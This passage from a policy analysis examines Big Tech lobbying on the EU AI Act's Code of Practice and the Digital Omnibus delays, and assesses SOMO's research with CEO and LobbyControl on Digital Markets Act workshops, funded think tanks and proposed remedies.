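Like CEO and LobbyControl, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) criticised the access. They wrote in June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Its partner Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. The third member was CEPS, the think tank with Google and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told CEO that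 such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that CEO and LobbyControl planned to take this matter to the Ombudsman too.

The best evidence that lobbying changed the Code concerns discrimination. The second draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but only to consider other risks. It listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as systemic. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for it to become optional, and the third draft made that change.

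The 13 experts may have had other reasons for the change, since the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate too. Still, two competitors requested the change in the same words and the next draft included it, which is strong evidence of influence. The third draft also softened the copyright rules that Google and Microsoft had opposed. Developers no longer had to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others. They only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

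Civil society groups protested in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), warning that developers could withhold information about optional risks from the European firms building on their models. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while others stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and its safety chapter reversed part of the change. Developers of the most powerful models must again consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify their models' systemic risks. But the chapter lists only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, so a developer must consider it but can decide that it is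 not a systemic risk of its model.

The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. In its statement *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, said the final Code still imposed a "disproportionate burden". Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

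The threat not to sign gave developers some leverage during the drafting, since a voluntary code is of little use if they don't sign it. One civil society representative told CEO that the organisers would give companies "enough to get them to sign". Signing also benefits companies because, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

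### The Digital Omnibus

SOMO traces the reopening of the Act to Mario Draghi's competitiveness report of September 2024, which cited the Act as a key example of over-regulation. SOMO says Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies while preparing the report, but consulted only one consumer organisation. That is a fair criticism of how he gathered evidence, though a report on competitiveness was likely to draw heavily on business. It doesn't show that he got his opinion of the Act from the companies.

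Draghi's argument then became part of the Commission's programme. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission promised to cut red tape in its April 2025 AI plan and echoed Draghi's call to close the innovation gap with competitors. The Code's drafters were therefore working out the details of a law from the previous Commission while the new one was promising simpler rules.

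SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025, Big Tech companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and members of Parliament twice per working day. That comes to well over 100 meetings with the Commission and about 250 in Parliament. AI was the most discussed topic at the Commission meetings, but SOMO doesn't say how many of them concerned the Act or what the companies asked for.

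The US government also applied pressure. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over taxes and fines on American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says the letter also called for a pause in implementing the Act. SOMO describes this as companies using American trade policy to get what they want, and argues that it is working. But the US government had its own reasons, and had already objected to the rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, under President Biden. SOMO cites no document linking the later threats to a particular change in the Act.

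SOMO presents the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, as the result of lobbying after the law passed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes it as a package to reduce administrative and compliance burdens for business. The Commission wanted to link the start of the duties for high-risk AI to when standards became available, with a final deadline in case they came too late.

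CEO and LobbyControl made the more detailed case in January 2026 with *Article by article*, which compared the companies' lobbying demands with the proposal. But as with the foundation-model rules, a match doesn't show whose request the Commission was answering, because others besides Big Tech also wanted a delay.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause to the rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also urged the EU to pause them. Many European companies had their own reasons to want more time, because they would have to comply with the high-risk duties as makers or users of AI for hiring, banking or medical devices.

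The standards were also late. The European Commission had wanted them in 2025, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and was considering other ways to help companies comply. Without standards, companies would have had to meet requirements such as "acceptable" risk with little guidance on what they meant. This is probably the best argument for a postponement, and it would hold even if no company had lobbied for one.

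The delay may be partly connected to lobbying, though. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed one of JTC 21's standards by more than a year, and some of the people CEO interviewed suspected that Big Tech had caused such delays on purpose to keep the work at international level. CEO found no document showing this intention. Even if the suspicion is wrong, the companies' push for an unsuitable standard contributed to the delay that later justified more time.

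The amendments entered into force in July 2026 with fixed dates, as the table shows.

| Duties for | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2027 |

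Companies therefore got 16 more months to comply for most high-risk uses and another year for AI in regulated products. The amendments also tightened the law by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of real people. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, had welcomed the Commission's proposal but asked for bolder changes.

The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, the part of the Act that Big Tech had fought hardest in 2023. The rules for these models already apply, though DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a two-year grace period for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, even those that, like Meta, did not sign the Code.

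## How does SOMO investigate lobbying with other groups, and what does it want changed?

CEO and LobbyControl did most of the research on AI Act lobbying, but SOMO worked with them to investigate workshops on another law, the Digital Markets Act. Their method would also work for the AI Act, though anyone using it there could make the same mistake they did.

### Who does what

Margarida Silva connects SOMO with CEO, where she worked when she co-wrote *The Lobby Network* in 2021. SOMO's page *Margarida Silva* describes her job at CEO as research and campaigning against corporate influence on EU policy. In *The Lobby Network*, Bank and colleagues identified 612 companies, groups and associations that lobbied on EU digital policy. They also described how Big Tech used think tanks, law firms and consultancies to spread its message, and quoted SOMO on the companies' growing power.

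Silva kept requesting records after moving to SOMO. In *DMA workshops*, da Silva (2023) asked the Commission who had attended four early workshops on the Digital Markets Act. The groups also campaign together. Silva, Vranken, Bank and the trade unionist Oliver Roethig wrote an article backing a demand by members of Parliament to bar Amazon's lobbyists from the building (Social Europe, *Margarida Silva*).

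### The workshop investigation

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. For example, it bars them from favouring their own products over competitors'. In March 2024 the Commission held public workshops where Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft answered questions about how they were complying. The workshops drew nearly 4,000 registrations, and the Commission asked everyone who signed up to declare any affiliation with a gatekeeper.

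In *Attendees DMA compliance workshops*, Vranken (2024) asked the Commission for the list of participants, their organisations and declared affiliations. The Commission withheld participants' names for privacy reasons and sent lists of organisations without the affiliations. Vranken asked again and received an "updated list".

Silva and colleagues then looked for links that participants might not have declared. They checked law firms against court cases, a legal directory and the firms' own websites. They checked lobbying firms against the Transparency Register and LobbyFacts. For trade associations and think tanks, they also used the gatekeepers' disclosures to American investors. They could not check individual academics because they did not have their names.

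They found that 848 registrations, or 21 per cent, came from organisations with ties to a gatekeeper. Law firms accounted for more than half of these. The gatekeepers' own employees made up another 5 per cent, for a total of 26 per cent. Business users and competitors without known ties made up 19 per cent, and civil society groups 1 per cent.

These figures count registrations rather than people, so the ten employees of the law firm Freshfields who signed up for both the Apple and Meta workshops each appear at least twice. The figures also include registrants with ties to any gatekeeper, even if the workshop was about a different one. Only 282 registrations came from lawyers, lobbyists and trade associations with ties to the company under review. That number excludes think tanks and economic consultancies, which employed some of the other registrants. Some others probably had a rival gatekeeper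 as a client and may have come to criticise the company under review.

The groups added the 282 to the gatekeepers' 106 employees and compared the total of 388 with the roughly 80 officials who enforce the law. But a lawyer who signs up for a workshop may spend little other time on the Digital Markets Act, while the officials work on it for a living. The companies surely have more resources than the Commission's unit, but this ratio is a poor measure of the gap.

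### What the correction changed

The groups at first accused most of the linked participants of hiding their ties. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in its press release that "almost all participants ignored the request" to disclose, and heise online's *Lobbycontrol* repeated that only a few had complied. Then CCIA Europe, a trade association named in the study, produced documents showing it had declared its ties to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. The Commission's file had left out most participants' answers.

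| Claim | Evidence | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| About one in five registrations came from organisations with ties to a gatekeeper | Public registers, court cases, websites and investor disclosures | Stands |
| Almost none of them declared these ties when registering | The Commission's incomplete file | Wrong; many did, but the groups give no new count |
| Speakers from two funded groups did not mention their funding during the discussions | What they said at the workshops | Stands |
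| Big Tech's allies distorted the debate | Mainly the same two speakers | Not shown |

One of the two speakers was Mike Sax of ACT | The App Association, which says it represents app developers and gets half of its USD 13.5 million budget from Apple. Sax spoke at the Apple and Amazon workshops and later wrote online that Apple was clearly committed to meeting the law's requirements. Five days later, the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's restrictions on app developers. The other was Lazar Radic of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank that receives money from Amazon and Meta. He sat beside an Amazon lobbyist and asked Amazon whether complying was costly.

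The Commission caused the error, but the groups could have caught it before publication by checking with CCIA Europe, which had proof of its disclosure. Silva and colleagues put a correction at the top of SOMO's version and removed the accusation against CCIA Europe. The summary below the correction still says that most of the ties were undisclosed. In November 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's version had no correction and still contained the accusation.

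da Silva (2024), in *Booking DMA compliance workshop*, requested the same kind of information about a later event, again including declared affiliations. The European Commission's *2025 Alphabet DMA compliance workshop* (2025) links to a list of participants, so researchers no longer have to request one for that event. The approach has also reached the AI Act. A request on AsktheEU (2025) sought the affiliations of people who attended the Commission's "reality checks" while it was preparing the Digital Omnibus.

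### Do funders change what organisations say?

SOMO accepts that each funded organisation may believe its own analysis, but argues that companies don't pay for research on pending laws out of altruism. *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards* (Silva and Norigami, 2026) lists ten organisations that replied to the series, but none of the Big Tech companies replied.

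The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the parent of the Center for Data Innovation, called the suggestion that funding shaped its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It said it had criticised large technology companies and supported reforms they disliked. Allied for Startups, which receives money from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, also denied that sponsors influenced its positions. It said its funding reflected the "deep interdependence" between American money and the growth of technology companies.

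ACT said its sponsors had no input into its positions. Bloomberg had quoted former employees who said Apple played a dominant role behind the scenes, but ACT called the article "highly questionable" and said someone had paid a former employee to make false accusations. SOMO points out that the article refers to four former employees. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote two reports on the Digital Markets Act for Amazon, said its conclusions were its own and the work was not lobbying.

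Both sides could be partly right, because a company can buy an opinion or fund someone who already holds it. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing what an organisation said before and after the money started or stopped, and checking whether similar organisations that never received any changed their positions over the same period. Contracts that let a sponsor approve a text, or drafts with a sponsor's changes, would be more direct evidence.

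Another test is how an organisation acts when its sponsor and the people it represents want different things. ACT warned, as Apple did, that alternative app stores could damage consumer trust and security, although such stores would give developers another way to sell their apps. That is suspicious, but some developers may share the concern. ITIF's criticism of its funders would count in its favour if the criticism concerned laws that mattered to those funders. Both of Oxera's reports for Amazon found that the law was likely to reduce innovation. Knowing whether Amazon could have kept an unfavourable report private would help readers judge whether it influenced the findings.

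The Connected Commerce Council is a clearer case. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google funded its work in the EU. The group sent members of Parliament voting recommendations in the name of small businesses, but when journalists contacted those businesses, most did not remember signing, which is a good reason to call this astroturfing. The group told SOMO that its website discloses the partnership with Google, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the signatures.

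Much of SOMO's argument holds even if funding never changes anyone's mind. In May 2021, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, organised a discussion with Apple on how the Digital Markets Act would affect small firms. The speakers included Allied for Startups and ACT, both of which received Apple funding, and a consultancy that did research for Google. The speakers may all have been sincere, but Apple's money still influenced which opinions the audience heard.

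### Disclosure, exposure and coalitions

SOMO's *Recoding the system* proposes eight "counter-strategies" against Big Tech lobbying. Three apply directly to the EU, while some are mainly responses to events outside Europe, such as Google's use of its own platform to campaign against a bill in Brazil.

The first change SOMO wants is disclosure. It wants organisations to state their funding and conflicts of interest whenever they publish research or take part in policy discussions, and companies to name everyone they fund worldwide. After the workshop study, the three groups also asked the Commission to make speakers declare their interests before they speak and to bar front groups from attending in person.

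The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) shares this concern and asked the Commission to make disclosure compulsory for speakers at its competition events. It warned that officials who report that "many" people at an event held a view may give too much weight to opinions that companies paid for. The European Union's *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025), a note to the OECD, also acknowledges that officials may mistake an expert's paid work for independent advice. It lists many safeguards, but none requires speakers at public events to say who pays them.

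The same note describes the Commission's guidance for competition cases, which asks companies that submit economic evidence to include the raw data and software code. If the EU asked for the same with commissioned studies on proposed laws, officials and critics could check a consultancy's results instead of guessing its motives.

BEUC concedes that disclosure will not make resources more equal. Disclosure also has to reach the audience. ACT confirmed in 2023 that half its money came from Apple, but people listening to Sax the following year would not have learned that from him.

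SOMO goes further and says society should reject Big Tech funding of non-governmental organisations, think tanks and research bodies. That would include Apple's funding of European Digital Rights, which made up 1.5 per cent of the group's annual budget. The group criticises Apple publicly and has even lodged complaints about compliance with the Digital Markets Act. A ban on such donations would do little to stop corporate influence, and disclosure would let readers judge for themselves.

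SOMO's second proposal is to expose lobbyists and the politicians who listen to them. Exposure has had some effect. After reports by the media and civil society, members of Parliament filed complaints against Amazon, Google and Meta, and against groups they funded. *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a briefing for new members by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, explains how think tanks' reports and events may reflect their funders' interests. But the false accusation against CCIA Europe gave the industry an easy reason to distrust the groups' other findings.

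Third, SOMO wants broad coalitions that include trade unions, climate groups and small businesses. Small businesses could be especially useful because Big Tech often claims to speak for them. The European Digital SME Alliance, which takes no Big Tech money, supported the workshop study. SOMO says partners need not agree on every detail. They might disagree on AI, since small firms that develop models may want lighter rules themselves.

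### Competition policy

SOMO's other remedies would reduce the companies' control of markets. According to the European AI Fund's *Margarida Silva*, the start-up study, *The real winners of the AI Race*, came out of a fellowship in which Silva traced the suppliers and business partners of generative AI companies. SOMO found that the start-ups depended on Nvidia's chips and Big Tech's infrastructure, and that 9 of the 12 sold their models through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's platforms.

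Most start-ups that need thousands of chips rent capacity from a cloud provider, though they can also buy the chips or use a public supercomputer. Elon Musk's xAI built its own data centre but also used Amazon's cloud. Hugging Face trained one model on a French public supercomputer and another on Amazon's infrastructure.

Control of the platforms where AI models are sold also matters. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives, but its contract with Amazon limited its choice to models available on Amazon's cloud.

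Because the start-ups depend on Big Tech, SOMO warns that helping "national champions" may strengthen the dominant firms. The inference is plausible, but the study counts relationships rather than money. It does not show how much of a subsidy would reach Big Tech, or whether a start-up could change providers if prices rose. Aleph Alpha, the German company that lobbied alongside Mistral in 2023, mostly avoided Big Tech apart from Nvidia. It later stopped pursuing large models, and its chief executive said that they were hard to turn into a working business. The study also gives some support to Allied for Startups, since some start-ups that depend this heavily on Big Tech may sincerely want the same policies.

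In the 2024 joint submission on generative AI, SOMO and other civil society groups asked the Commission for four changes:

- a new power to investigate whole markets, like those in the UK and Germany;
- use of the Digital Markets Act against dominant cloud providers, and possibly foundation models;
- scrutiny of partnerships and minority investments, which EU merger law can miss because it looks for "decisive influence";
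- a presumption against takeovers by dominant firms, so that the buyer has to justify the deal.

The start-up study adds that governments should regulate cloud services like utilities or separate them from the companies' other businesses, and make it easier for customers to switch.

Goodwin's *Antitrust and Regulatory Shorts* (2026) reports that several respondents to a review of the Digital Markets Act complained that the Commission had still not designated any cloud services. Some also disagreed with one of SOMO's premises, because they thought newcomers could overcome the large companies' data advantage, partly by using public datasets.

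Even if these measures made AI markets more competitive, they might not reduce lobbying much. A much smaller Meta could still afford the company's EUR 10 million lobbying budget. Bank and colleagues found in 2021 that the ten largest spenders accounted for almost a third of the technology industry's lobbying budget. If regulators broke up those ten, most of the other spending would remain, although part of it comes from trade associations that Big Tech helps fund.

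Competition could help in other ways. Silva and Norigami argue that Big Tech's political power comes partly from controlling how people get and share information, and a company with less of that control would have less leverage over governments. Rivals may also lobby against each other. The records that da Silva obtained list Spotify, Epic Games and the Coalition for App Fairness, as well as Apple and Google, as participants in a 2023 workshop on app stores.

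On the AI Act, though, rivals often want the same thing. Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed strict duties for model developers in 2023, as Google and Microsoft did. A more competitive market would have more companies with an interest in opposing such duties. SOMO's competition measures would therefore probably do less to protect the AI Act than to protect laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which give smaller firms rights against larger ones.
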